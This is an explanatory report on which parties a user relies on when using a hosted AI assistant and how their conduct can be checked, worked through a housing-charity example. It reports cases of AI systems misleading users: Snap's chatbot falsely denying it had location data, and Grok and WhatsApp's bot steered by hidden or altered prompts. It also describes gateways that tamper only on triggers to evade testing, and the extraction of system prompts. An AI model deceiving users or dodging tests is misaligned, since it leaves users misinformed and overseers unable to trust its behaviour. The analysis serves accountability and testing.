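# Whom a user must trust when using a hosted AI model, and what can be checked

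## The parties between a user and a hosted model's answer

A hosted AI model runs on computers that belong to someone other than the user. The user types a question into a web page or an app, the question travels to a data center, and the answer comes back. The company named on the web page is often not the one that made the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a customer service chatbot that one company designs and another company's general-purpose model powers.

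Several organizations are involved in answering a user's question. The operator builds the assistant and writes its instructions. The developer trained the model. The host, which may be the same company as the developer, operates the machines that run the model. A chip maker produced the processors in those machines. The user typically deals only with the operator and may never learn who the others are.

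Suppose a tenant in England gets an eviction notice in September 2026 under Section 21, the "no fault" procedure that let landlords evict tenants without giving a reason. She asks the online assistant on a housing charity's website whether the notice is valid. Citizens Advice's *Top tips for private renters as Renters' Rights Act comes into force* (2026) explains that private landlords have not been able to issue Section 21 notices since May 1, 2026. An assistant that says the notice is valid could lead her to give up her home unnecessarily.

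The charity is fictional, but real assistants are built the same way. In New York, the tenants' organization Housing Court Answers offers Roxanne, which helps renters enforce their right to repairs. According to Legal IT Insider's *A2J*, the organization made it with New York University School of Law and the software firm Josef, using a Josef product that relies on OpenAI's technology. In London, the Centre for Homelessness Impact's *AI chatbot to offer housing advice* (2026) describes a trial of Housing Helper, a chatbot that assesses a person's situation and drafts letters to landlords. The trial offers it to a random half of the residents whom Southwark council identifies, and results are due in spring 2027.

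### Weights, prompts and endpoints

A language model consists largely of weights, which are numbers set by training that determine how the model responds to a given text. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to correct the model's mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Further training then adapts the model to particular uses. In inference, which follows training, the host's computers calculate an answer from a user's question and the weights. The weights normally don't change during inference, so the developer's choices affect every answer, even if the developer has no part in the conversation.

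The charity in the example writes a system prompt but does not change the weights. A system prompt is text that goes to the model before the user's message and sets how the model should behave. The charity's prompt tells the model to answer only housing questions, use plain English, and give the charity's phone number if a court date is near. Users usually do not see it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) classes the weights as part of the model and the system prompt as an input to it. The distinction matters in practice because examining the weights reveals nothing about the prompt. Two charities can rent the same model, write different system prompts, and end up with assistants that answer the tenant differently.

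The charity's software reaches the model through an endpoint, a network address that accepts prompts and returns answers. Each request names the model the charity wants. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) treats such a name as a claim by the host, because no cryptographic evidence comes with it.

Some models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights and run them. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, ETH Zurich, 2026) classes Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 as open-weight and OpenAI's GPT-5 as closed, meaning that outsiders can reach it only through an endpoint. A person who downloads an open-weight model can check the file by computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and comparing it with the hash the developer published. The tenant has no copy to check. Even if the charity picks an open-weight model, the file sits on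 the host's disk, where neither the tenant nor the charity can compute its hash. The charity is also unlikely to run the model itself because, as *Ventor-QTest* notes, open weights do not make self-hosting cheap.

### The path of one question

The tenant types her question and pastes in the notice, which includes her name, her address and her landlord's name. Her browser encrypts the message and sends it to the charity's server. Other people on the network may see that she is visiting the charity's site but cannot read what she writes. Her browser accepts the site as genuine because a certificate authority, an organization that vouches for the identity of websites, has signed the site's certificate. She therefore relies on this authority, which she has never heard of, before her question reaches the server.

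The encryption ends at the charity's server, where the charity can read, keep and change the message. Its software puts the system prompt in front, adds the earlier turns of the conversation and perhaps a few passages from the charity's own pages on eviction, and sends it all on. The tenant sees none of these additions. If a software firm supplies the assistant, as Josef does for Roxanne, that firm's systems may also be able to read, keep and change the text.

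Some operators send their requests through a gateway, a service that offers several companies' models at one address and tracks billing. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gateway ends one encrypted connection and opens another, so the whole exchange is readable inside it. Whoever runs the gateway can copy the notice, reword the question or replace the answer, and the operator's software cannot tell the model's answer from a substitute.

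The host receives the request at its endpoint and decrypts it again. Its software may screen the text for forbidden content. It then selects a machine and a set of weights and runs inference. The host can read, store and alter the question, and it can also load different weights or compress them to save money. On ordinary servers, the host's staff have the same access. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes data and models in traditional computing as visible to system administrators in plaintext. NVIDIA sells chips meant to prevent this exposure and so has a reason to emphasize it, but Xie and colleagues assume much the same about anyone who controls a gateway's machine.

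The chip maker normally receives no text, but all the host's software runs on its processors, and a flaw in them could undo any protection in the software above them. A developer that is also the host has all the host's powers. If the charity has instead chosen an open-weight model on another company's machines, the developer never sees the tenant's question and can influence the answer only through the weights.

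The answer travels back through the host, the gateway and the charity, and each can edit it. The tenant sees a finished paragraph under the charity's logo.

Neumann and Singh observe in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party can generally see and control only the parts it manages, so no single party can describe the whole path from its own knowledge. The charity can show its system prompt but can't see which weights are in use. The host knows which weights it loaded but not why the charity's prompt leaves out half the law. The parts also interact. Neumann and Singh compare such a system to a blended soup, where someone who notices that the taste is off may be unable to name the ingredient. Suppose the charity's eviction page is a year old and the system prompt restricts the model to the charity's own pages. The model may then repeat the old law when it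 would otherwise have given the current one, even though the weights are sound and the restriction was a sensible precaution against invented advice.

### What it means to trust them

Trust here means relying on a party whose conduct one has not checked. In *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes*, the computer scientist Nick Szabo (2001) endorses replacing "trusts" with "is vulnerable to", a substitution he credits to Alan Karp, Mark Miller and others. The tenant is vulnerable to the charity, the gateway, the host, the chip maker and the developer, meaning that their mistakes or misconduct could hurt her, not that any of them has done wrong. Szabo makes an exception for well-informed trust, such as confidence in body armor after thorough tests, where the substitution would reverse the meaning. A good check makes the tenant's trust in a party somewhat better informed.

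The tenant's vulnerability raises three separate questions: whether the system is what its providers claim it is, whether the conversation stays private, and whether the system acts in her interest. A good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the others. The host may run exactly the model it names and still keep every conversation for years. The Tenants' Union of NSW, an Australian tenants' organization, warns that text typed into a public AI tool usually ends up on external servers and may be used to train future models, even after the user deletes the conversation. A well-secured machine could also keep the tenant's question secret while using a system prompt that a landlords' association had paid for.

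Whether the answer is correct is a separate question. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) distinguishes competence trust, the belief that an assistant has the skills for its task, from alignment trust, the belief that the assistant or its developers have the right motives. An assistant can be genuine, private and well-meant and still give a wrong answer. A housing lawyer can catch the error without knowing anything about servers, and for a question as clear-cut as this tenant's that is probably the quickest check, though the tenant may see no need for it. In *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk* (2026), Bouzekrai, a law student writing about a housing clinic, recalls a client who arrived with nine legal grounds in a confident, orderly case that AI had plainly helped to shape. The issues were real, but some of the advice was incomplete and some was "subtly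 but significantly off". One client cannot show how common this is, but the case suggests that a confident tone is poor evidence of sound advice.

In *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) argues that people trust AI systems because they confuse two kinds of trust. Interpersonal trust rests on morals and reputation among people who know each other. Social trust is confidence that strangers will behave reliably, and it rests mostly on laws and security technology. A friend and the post office may both deliver a package across town, but only trust in the friend is interpersonal. People already mistake companies for friends, and Schneier expects them to do this more with AI because it converses in natural language, which leads them to ascribe human traits to it, because it will learn intimate things about them, and because they will often have no real alternative. He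 calls such services double agents because they appear to work for the user while also working for the company that owns them.

This is argument and forecast, with no measurements to support it, but the tenant's situation makes it easy to believe. She is frightened and perhaps cannot pay a lawyer, the reply is patient and polite, and the charity's name appears above it. She may have good reason to trust the charity, but she then also trusts a host and a developer that the charity has never inspected.

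### Four ways a trusted party fails

People usually think of failures caused by bad intent, as when the host bills the charity for the model it ordered but runs a cheaper one that misses the change in the law. A party can also fail the user through carelessness. If the charity forgets to update its system prompt after May 1, the assistant calls the notice valid. Legal compulsion can make an honest party act against the user. A court might order the host to produce stored conversations, including the one where the tenant mentioned that she sublets a room. In an intrusion, an outsider takes over a party's powers. A criminal might break into the gateway and add a fake law firm's phone number to every answer about eviction.

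An intrusion of roughly this sort has happened. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) cites the LiteLLM incident, in which malicious code got into a package of relay software, the kind of program that gateways run on. A single person inside a company can also tamper with its model. Zingg and colleagues treat this malicious insider as a different adversary from a malicious developer. A reputable company can still have a malicious insider, so its reputation gives users only limited assurance.

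The four failures call for different remedies. A contract with penalties gives the host a reason not to cheat, but it does not prevent break-ins or override a court order. Deleting conversations promptly leaves little to hand over under a later court order or to steal in a later break-in, but it does not help if the host runs the wrong model. Regular test questions are good at finding carelessness, because a careless party does not try to hide its mistakes. They work less well against malice. Xie and colleagues describe gateways that tamper only on a chosen trigger, such as a keyword or a certain number of requests, so a tester with a finite list of questions sees only good behavior.

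### Two older arguments about relying on others

Publishing the parties' code and prompts for experts to read would not be enough to settle these questions. Ken Thompson showed why in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), using the example of a compiler, the program that turns source code, which people can read, into the binary that a machine executes. The C compiler is itself written in C, so each new compiler has to be produced by an existing one.

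Thompson built the trick in three stages. He started with programs that print their own complete source, and noted that they can include any amount of extra code and reproduce that too. Next he showed that a compiler can retain information its source no longer contains. To add a symbol for the vertical tab character, a programmer writes the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it once. The source can then use the symbol in place of the number, because the compiler's binary contains the number.

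In the last stage, Thompson altered the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it inserted a second password known to him. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added another alteration that made the compiler detect when it was compiling its own source and insert both alterations. After compiling this version once, he could restore the clean source. Each new compiler built with the altered one would still contain both alterations, with no trace in any source file.

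Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have used another program that handles programs, or the hardware's microcode, and that tampering is harder to detect at lower levels. In the tenant's case, a lawyer might read the charity's published system prompt and find it fair, but this would not check the weights, the chip or the software that delivers the prompt. Taken literally, Thompson's conclusion leaves nobody anything to rely on, since no one creates every layer alone. The lecture's subtitle offers a more usable version, that perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software.

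Software engineers partly solve this problem with reproducible builds, in which outsiders compile the published source and confirm that they get the same binary. Zingg and colleagues list this among the checks on open-source software, though users must still place some trust in the build tools. They argue that the method does not carry over to AI models because current large-scale training does not produce the same weights twice, few organizations could afford to repeat it, and people cannot learn how a model behaves by reading its weights the way they can with a program's code.

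Szabo asked how a design could rely on fewer parties. He argued that assuming a trusted third party introduces a security hole that someone must then plug by other means. He had worked on implementing a certificate authority and thought it by far the most expensive component of its system. His method is to list every party a design relies on, state what each should and should not do, estimate the cost and risk, and then replace large, vague dependencies with small, definite ones. He saw promise in hardware that lets a client remotely confirm which code a server is running. He conceded that the user must still trust the hardware's maker, but that maker neither installs the code nor operates the server, so cheating would require more than one party to decide to do it.

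Szabo prefers designs that make third parties unnecessary. Schneier instead wants government to regulate the companies behind these services, because he thinks the market alone will not make them trustworthy. Schneier's remedy is more realistic for the tenant, who cannot run a large model at home or redesign the charity's system. Szabo's inventory is useful to the charity, which can drop the gateway or choose a different host. He also allows the charity to leave a small security hole open where nobody is likely to exploit it.

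### Ranking the evidence

A dishonest party can fake some kinds of evidence about its conduct more easily than others. This table lists the weakest kind first.

| Kind of evidence | In the example | Who can obtain it | What a dishonest party would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | The host's terms state that it deletes conversations | Anyone who reads the terms; usually only the charity can enforce them | Write a false sentence |
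| Published document | The charity posts its system prompt | Anyone | Publish one text and use another |
| Behavioral test | Someone asks the assistant questions with known answers | The tenant, for a few questions; the charity or researchers, for thousands | Behave well whenever a test seems likely |
| Audit | An outside body examines the host's records and machines | Regulators and appointed auditors; others see at most their report | Mislead the auditor, or change things afterwards |
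| Cryptographic or hardware evidence | A chip signs a statement of which software it loaded | Whoever runs software that can verify the signature, more likely the charity than the tenant | Break the chip's protection or obtain a signing key |

The order doesn't show how much each check covers. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing records of what goes into and comes out of a hosted model, acknowledges that its signatures don't establish whether there are hidden prompts, which exact weights were used, or whether the answer is true. A signature from a malicious issuer proves only that this issuer signed. Similarly, Xie and colleagues note that a chip's signed statements establish which code is running, not that the code is harmless. An auditor is easier to fool than a signature scheme, but can ask who paid for the system prompt or whether anyone at the charity reviews bad answers. The order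 can also reverse in particular cases, since a thousand well-chosen test questions probably reveal more than an auditor's two-day visit.

The tenant and the charity also have unequal access. Zingg and colleagues find that the user of a closed model can run only black-box checks, which means sending in questions and studying the answers. The charity can also negotiate terms, test the endpoint on a schedule, ask the host for audit reports and choose a host whose hardware produces signed statements. The tenant will therefore have to rely on the charity for most of what she could learn about the host, and will get it as a sentence on the charity's website about checks she did not see.

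## Checking the instructions an operator gives the model

The charity in the example writes the system prompt, so it can change what the tenant reads without altering the weights or the machines. If it added one sentence telling the model to treat notices from its partner landlords as valid, a sound model on uncompromised hardware would give her a wrong answer in the same polite tone as a right one.

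### How the prompt reaches the model

A chat window shows separate messages, but the model receives one long text, with special markers where the system prompt, the earlier turns and the new question begin. The model continues this text with an answer. It has no memory of its own between turns, so the system prompt has to be in the input every time.

The model calculates its answer from both the system prompt and the user's message, and nothing in this arrangement forces it to put the system prompt first. It learns this ranking in training, where developers give it conversations with conflicting instructions and reward answers that follow the higher-ranked one. Operators want this ranking because they could not build much without it. If any user could cancel the charity's instructions by typing new ones, the charity could not keep its assistant to housing questions or make sure it gives out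 the phone number when a court date is near.

in.gr's *Οδηγίες συστήματος* ("System instructions"), a Greek news report that draws on the Washington Post, cites the researcher Anna Neumann on this ranking. System prompts are also a quick and cheap way to adjust a model, since the alternative is another round of training. Some are very long. Ásgeir Thor Johnson, an Icelandic hobbyist, got popular chatbots to reveal prompts of between 2,300 and 27,000 words. Most of the rules he found concern the chatbot's personality or company policy, and some are odd. OpenAI instructed its programming tool Codex not to mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant, apparently because users had noticed that ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins.

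### What operators may order

The companies that train the largest models publish rules about what operators can do with them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, using fixed rules and defaults that others can override. It calls the operator a "developer". UCSF's guide *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* gives the order of authority in the December 18, 2025 version as root, system, developer and user. The first two levels belong to OpenAI, so the charity, as the developer, ranks below OpenAI and above the tenant. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, adds two lower levels: guidelines, which anyone's instructions can override, and untrusted text such as a pasted document, whose instructions the model should ignore by default.

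OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains what each level is for. Neither operators nor users can override the hard rules, which mostly forbid behavior that could contribute to catastrophes or direct physical harm, break the law, or undermine the order of authority. Almost everything else is a default. The charity may set the tone, depth and format of answers, and even their point of view. Tone can change with the context, but truthfulness and objectivity change only if someone explicitly tells the model to change them.

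That leaves an operator a good deal of room, so the tenant needs to know whether it may slant answers without telling her. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* says an earlier version of the spec barred operators from having the model pose as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. Under that rule, a landlords' association could offer an assistant that openly argues the landlord's side, but could not use the same instructions for an assistant on a page headed "free impartial advice". OpenAI can cut off an operator's access to its models for breaking its policies, but only if it notices the violation.

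OpenAI holds itself to a stricter rule, promising never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products it runs itself, such as ChatGPT. The promise does not cover the charity's assistant, even if that assistant uses the same model.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares the operator to a relatively trusted employer. Claude should follow unusual or restrictive instructions if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them, but should give less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm grows. An operator may confine Claude to certain tasks, give it another name and personality, and have it decline certain questions, but may not turn it against users. Regardless of the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, so they can look elsewhere, and should point them to emergency services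 when a life is at risk. It should also not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, manipulate users against their interests, or help with illegal acts against them, such as unlawful discrimination.

For the tenant, the most useful of these protections is probably the rule that the model must tell her what it cannot help with. The charity could reasonably forbid its assistant to discuss compensation claims. If she asked about one, a model that followed Anthropic's rule would tell her it could not help, and she would know to ask a lawyer. Without the rule, the model might give her an answer that seemed complete.

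These limits are what OpenAI intends, but they protect her only as far as training instilled them. OpenAI gives several reasons why a model may depart from the Spec. It usually writes the Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead of its current models. Training may lag behind a change in the text or accidentally teach the wrong behavior. No training process covers every situation, and a model can learn to give the right answers for reasons that fail in a new setting. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a test suite that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the Spec. The results describe the model's behavior in OpenAI's test scenarios, which do not include the charity's prompt. An open-weight model offers even less assurance, because whoever runs it can train the limits out and no developer can cut off access.

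### Snap, Grok and WhatsApp

Early in 2023 the social media company Snap launched My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's models, and in April it announced that all 750 million monthly Snapchat users would get it. Kahn and Robison (2023), in *Snap’s ‘My AI’ chatbot tells users it doesn’t know their location*, report that David An, a software developer and mathematics student, found the user's city and local time in the chatbot's instructions, along with the order "Do not mention the user's current location unless it's particularly relevant to the dialogue." When An asked whether My AI knew where he was, it replied that it couldn't access his location. Other users got the same denial and then, in the same conversation, directions to the nearest McDonald's. Kahn and Robison reproduced similar exchanges.

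Kahn and Robison infer that Snap seems to have instructed the bot to deny having the data, but the line they quote only discourages mentioning the location. The model may have responded to that line with a false statement Snap hadn't asked for. If so, someone at Snap could have read the whole prompt and seen nothing wrong with it. Snap replied that My AI was experimental and could produce incorrect answers, and its product description disclosed that the bot had city-level location data. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, objected to calling the denial a lie because a chatbot has no intent, but thought it reasonable to expect a straight answer about privacy settings.

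In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorized change to the prompt Grok was already using. This was the insider problem in its simplest form, since the change required no access to the weights. xAI promised tighter review and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where anyone can see a file's earlier versions.

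Two months later Grok produced a run of antisemitic posts. In.gr reports that xAI responded by removing an instruction to tell things as they are and not be afraid to offend the politically correct. The company blamed an update, active for 16 hours, to code upstream of the model. Publishing the prompt had not prevented a second failure, but it does give outsiders a dated record in which to look for the cause, which users of most chatbots lack. After complaints that Grok often based its answers on Musk's posts, xAI has since added a rule to its prompt against relying on the views of Musk or xAI when a user asks for Grok's opinion on a contested political topic.

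The WhatsApp case, from October 2026, comes closest to the tenant's situation because it concerns people asking for help with their rights. Saltman (2026) reports in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* that his company, Redact, noticed text in WhatsApp's help pages that browsers received but never displayed. Redact then read all 545 pages linked from the help center and found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them. Most were harmless. According to TecnoAndroid's *WhatsApp, il chatbot di supporto aveva 102 istruzioni nascoste*, some protected users, for example by telling the chatbot not to suggest that a child give a false age.

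Two blocks of hidden text stood out. WhatsApp lets people delete an account only from inside the app, on their main phone and with a working number. For anyone who had lost the phone or the number, the hidden text gave the waiting periods for automatic deletion, which run up to 365 days in the United States, and added, "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." On the page about reporting and blocking, the hidden text barred the bot from citing WhatsApp's terms or privacy policy, or referring to privacy laws such as Europe's GDPR, once a user mentioned a lawyer, a lawsuit or a court, even if the user had brought up those documents or laws. The bot was to refer the user to a qualified legal professional. Yet in its privacy policy for Europe, WhatsApp tells users that they can complain to a regulator and names the law that gives them this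 right.

WIRED took the findings to Meta, WhatsApp's owner. According to Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026), the spokesman Joshua Breckman replied that the text was meant for WhatsApp's support chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a technical error that had since been corrected. He added that WhatsApp wants its support bots to give the best advice about WhatsApp, not legal advice, and that it informs users openly about their data rights elsewhere. He did not say how long the text had been exposed or whether other companies' chatbots had read it. *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Redact's checks found the two notes still there on the evening of October 15 and all 102 blocks gone by the early hours of October 18.

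Redact sells data deletion and gains from a story about accounts that people cannot delete, but the evidence does not come only from Redact. RBC-Ukraine reports that WIRED's journalists found the same instructions in archived copies of the pages from October 9, and Meta accepted in its explanation that they were real. TecnoAndroid points out that nobody has published conversations showing how the bot behaved. It adds that WhatsApp may have security reasons not to delete an account by hand when it cannot verify who is asking.

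Breckman's defense justifies part of the text, since a company can sensibly keep a support bot from interpreting contracts for someone who is threatening to sue. But telling a locked-out user that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice, and the deletion note didn't suggest a lawyer or any other outside help instead. The charity could do similar harm with good intentions if it wrote "Do not refer users to other organizations" to keep answers short. That instruction would stop the assistant from sending the tenant to her council, which might be able to act against the landlord.

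### What users notice

People rarely detect this sort of steering on their own. In an article republished by The Media Online, University of Michigan computer scientists Brian Jay Tang and Kang G. Shin describe an experiment in which they asked 179 people to complete everyday tasks with one of three chatbots. One was ordinary, another put undisclosed advertisements in its answers, and the third labeled its sponsored suggestions. The participants did not know the experiment was about advertising. Someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan, for example, might get a recommendation for a particular calorie-counting app as if it were impartial advice.

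Half of the participants who received sponsored and disclosed ads said they had not noticed any advertising language. Many thought the chatbot had affected their decisions, and some said they had let it decide for them completely. The ads made the chatbot perform 3% to 4% worse on many tasks, yet many participants preferred the answers with ads and found them friendlier and more helpful. The tenant's impression that an assistant serves her interests is therefore weak evidence that it does. The experiment used everyday tasks, however, and a person facing eviction might read more carefully or be too anxious to do so.

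An operator can also skew answers without meaning to. In *Position is Power* (2025), Anna Neumann and colleagues tested six commercial models with descriptions of 50 demographic groups, placed either in the system prompt or in the user's message. The placement affected how the models portrayed people and treated them in decision tasks. Suppose the charity's sign-up form asks about age, disability and immigration status, and its software copies the answers into the system prompt to tailor the assistant's advice. The tenant might then get different advice than if she had mentioned the same facts herself. She could not see the cause, and the charity would have no reason to suspect that the advice had changed.

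### Reading the prompt and asking the assistant

If the charity publishes its system prompt, anyone can check it, which is most useful for finding honest mistakes. A housing lawyer would spot a line that still describes Section 21 as it stood before May 1, or an instruction that keeps the assistant from mentioning the council. A bad rule in the published prompt is strong evidence that the live prompt contains it, because an operator has little reason to invent a rule that makes it look bad. Finding no bad rules is much weaker evidence that the live prompt has none, because the two may differ. Readers may also misjudge what a line will do, as the Snap case suggests.

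The tenant can also ask the assistant directly whether it has instructions that limit what it may tell her. This is easy to do, but she should not put much weight on the reply, because the model produces it like any other answer, under the influence of the same prompt. My AI, for example, falsely denied having a user's location. If the assistant describes its instructions, the description may be accurate, partly accurate or invented, because models can produce plausible text about themselves as easily as about anything else. An admission such as "I can't discuss complaints about this service" is more informative than a denial, and she can act on it by asking someone else.

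She will usually learn more by asking for the thing a bad rule would suppress. She could ask "Who outside this charity could check this answer?" or "Which official bodies deal with unlawful eviction notices?" and compare the answers with a government website. Snap's users discovered that its bot had access to location data in this way, by asking for the nearest restaurant instead of asking what information it had. If the assistant names the council and a law center, she has good evidence that no rule kept those names from her in this conversation. If it names nobody, the reason might be a rule, a gap in the charity's pages or chance, and she cannot tell which from one reply.

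### Comparing the assistant with the bare model

A tester can separate the effect of the charity's system prompt from chance by asking the same questions many times of both the assistant and the bare model, which is the same model reached through its endpoint without that prompt. Repetition is necessary because most hosts have the model pick its words partly at random, so its answers to the same question vary.

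The tester first writes the questions and decides what to count, such as whether an answer names any outside body that could help. The tester then puts each question to both versions in a fresh conversation, using the same model version and settings. A housing adviser scores the answers without knowing which version produced them.

Suppose the tester asks the bare model and the assistant the same question 50 times each. The bare model names an outside body in 35 answers (70%) and the assistant in 10 (20%), a gap of 50 percentage points. The gap's standard error, a measure of how far chance alone might move it, is the square root of (0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 50) + (0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50), or about 8.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from 33 to 67 points, so chance is a very poor explanation for the gap. If the assistant had named an outside body in 30 answers,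 the gap would be 10 points and the interval would run from about −9 to 29, so the tester could not tell a mild slant from none with 50 tries on each.

A clear difference shows that something other than the bare model shaped the answers. The system prompt is the most obvious explanation, but the charity's retrieved pages, a filter, a gateway that edits replies or a different set of weights could produce the same result. The charity can narrow down the cause by adding one part at a time, first giving the bare model the same retrieved passages and then adding the system prompt. It can also test a single sentence of the prompt by deleting only that sentence. An outsider who can use only the finished assistant can observe the overall difference but can't run these tests to find its cause.

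A difference between the assistant's answers and the bare model's also doesn't show that the assistant is worse, because the charity wrote its prompt to change the answers. If the model's training data ended before May 2026, the bare model may answer that the tenant's notice is valid, while the assistant, given the charity's current page, correctly answers that it is invalid. The tester therefore needs an independent standard for a good answer, in this case English housing law as a competent adviser would apply it.

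Finding no difference is reassuring only about the questions asked. If a tester draws 300 questions at random from those that tenants really send and finds no case of suppressed advice, the true rate among such questions is probably below 1% (a common rule of thumb divides three by the number of trials). A rule that applies only in special circumstances could still go undetected. WhatsApp's ban on discussing privacy law applied once a user mentioned a lawyer or a court, and a thousand questions without such a word would have missed it. A good set of test questions therefore includes some in which the user threatens to sue, complains about the charity itself, or asks about a landlord who donates to it. Given the findings by Neumann and colleagues, some questions should also differ only in who the user appears to be. The comparison can't detect any slant that training put into the weights,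 because the slant will appear on both sides.

The charity can run this test at little cost, most of it for the adviser's time. A researcher can run it if the charity names its model and allows automated questions. The tenant generally can't, because she doesn't know which model to compare with and needs an answer before her notice expires.

### Why a known prompt may not be the one in use

A published or leaked prompt shows the text as it was on a particular date, and operators can change the live version in minutes. The faulty Grok update was active for 16 hours, and a reader who checked the prompt the day before would not have seen it. If a leaked prompt comes from the chatbot's own output, the model may also have shortened, merged or made up some of the lines. Invention is unlikely when several people obtain identical wording, but even then the leak only shows what the model received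 on those days.

The system prompt is also only part of what the model reads. An assistant with a memory feature adds notes from the user's past conversations, one that looks things up adds the documents it finds, and some operators insert reminders partway through a long conversation. Each of these can carry instructions, and a published system prompt contains none of them. WhatsApp's hidden notes, for example, were inside individual help pages, under a code label containing "LLMInclude", which suggests that the bot received each note along with the page it was using. WhatsApp could perhaps have published its bot's main prompt in full without revealing the line about regulators.

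The authority of such inserted text depends on how the operator's software labels it. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* sets out an order of authority in which a model should by default ignore instructions found in untrusted text. But if the charity's software pastes its eviction page into the system prompt, every sentence on that page gets the charity's own authority, including any added by a careless volunteer or an intruder. For its disclosure to be meaningful, the charity should therefore publish the fixed prompt, the kinds of text that its software adds, and the date of each change. Proving that the model received this text before giving a particular answer would require signed evidence from the machine itself, which belongs with the checks on hardware.

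### Confidentiality and publication

Operators have real reasons to keep their instructions secret. Kahn and Robison explain that companies usually hide them for security and content moderation, because a list of what the bot must refuse helps people get around the restrictions. A business may also have spent months refining a prompt that a rival could copy in seconds. Some prompts contain ordinary confidential information, such as an internal phone number or an unannounced product. One of WhatsApp's hidden blocks forbade the bot to mention features not yet available to the public, and few users would feel wronged by that.

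The argument for publishing an operator's instructions is that users bear the consequences of rules they cannot see. Aitken told Kahn and Robison that companies should be transparent about these instructions. OpenAI similarly argues that publishing its Spec lets people tell whether behavior they dislike is a fault or a decision. That argument applies at least as strongly to an operator's prompt. A WhatsApp user whose bot did not mention a regulator could not have known whether it omitted the regulator by mistake, lacked the information or had been instructed to leave it out. Operators also cannot rely on secrecy for security, since Johnson obtained the prompts of the most popular chatbots as a hobby.

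These arguments apply to different lines of the prompt, so a compromise is possible. A rule on how to recognize an abusive request can stay private with little harm to the tenant. The case for hiding a rule that limits what she may learn about her own rights is much weaker, and the WhatsApp note on regulators is hard to defend on any of the grounds operators usually give. Regulators would have to decide whether the law requires disclosure. The housing charity has no competitors to worry about, and its prompt contains little that someone could misuse. It could post the whole text except for the internal phone numbers, keep the old versions online, and ask a housing adviser from another organization to read each change before it goes live.

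## How the model that answers can differ from the model named

An outsider who reads the charity's published prompt learns little about its assistant without also knowing which model receives that prompt. The charity pays for the model it names, but whoever receives the request decides what runs. It may be a compressed copy, a different model, or the right weights on faulty software. Any of these can happen without the provider lying, and the provider may have announced the change in a document that few users read.

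### Quantization

A host can run a model more cheaply by storing each weight with less precision. Developers commonly release weights as 16-bit numbers, so a model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits per weight, it needs 35 gigabytes. The smaller copy runs on fewer chips and usually answers faster, because moving weights from memory to the processor takes much of the inference time.

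The simplest method rounds weights to an evenly spaced grid. To set the spacing, the host takes the largest absolute value in a group of weights and divides it by the number of steps the format allows on each side of zero. If the largest weight is 0.70, a 4-bit format with steps from −7 to 7 has a spacing of 0.1, so a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2 and a weight of 0.04 becomes zero. With 8 bits and steps from −127 to 127, the spacing is about 0.0055 and 0.234 becomes 0.2315. One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the largest weight were 7.0, the 4-bit spacing would be 1 and every weight below 0.5 in absolute value would become zero. Hosts therefore use small groups, each with its own spacing.

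Each rounding error is tiny, but every step of the calculation adds up thousands of products of weights, and the errors do not always cancel. They matter most when two words are almost equally likely to come next. If the original model gives "invalid" a 51% chance and "valid" 49%, a small shift can make "valid" the more likely word. The same shift would hardly matter if the chances were 95% and 5%. Copies at 8 bits usually answer much like the original, while the damage at 4 bits and below varies with the model and the rounding method.

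Quantizing a model lets the host spend less on chips. The charity also gains if the host discloses the compression and passes on some of the savings, but it loses if it pays for full precision and gets less. The tenant loses if her question is close enough that the lower precision changes the model's answer. Some developers publish quantized versions themselves. Because a model's name often doesn't specify its precision, a host can quantize the model without stating anything false.

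### Routing

A router is software that reads an incoming message and chooses which of several models will answer it. Sending easy questions to a small model saves the provider money and gets the user an answer sooner. But the user may get a worse answer when the router misclassifies a hard question as easy. For example, it might classify a question about an eviction notice as easy because the question is short.

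When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, the name covered a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the router had not been working for part of launch day and that this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable.

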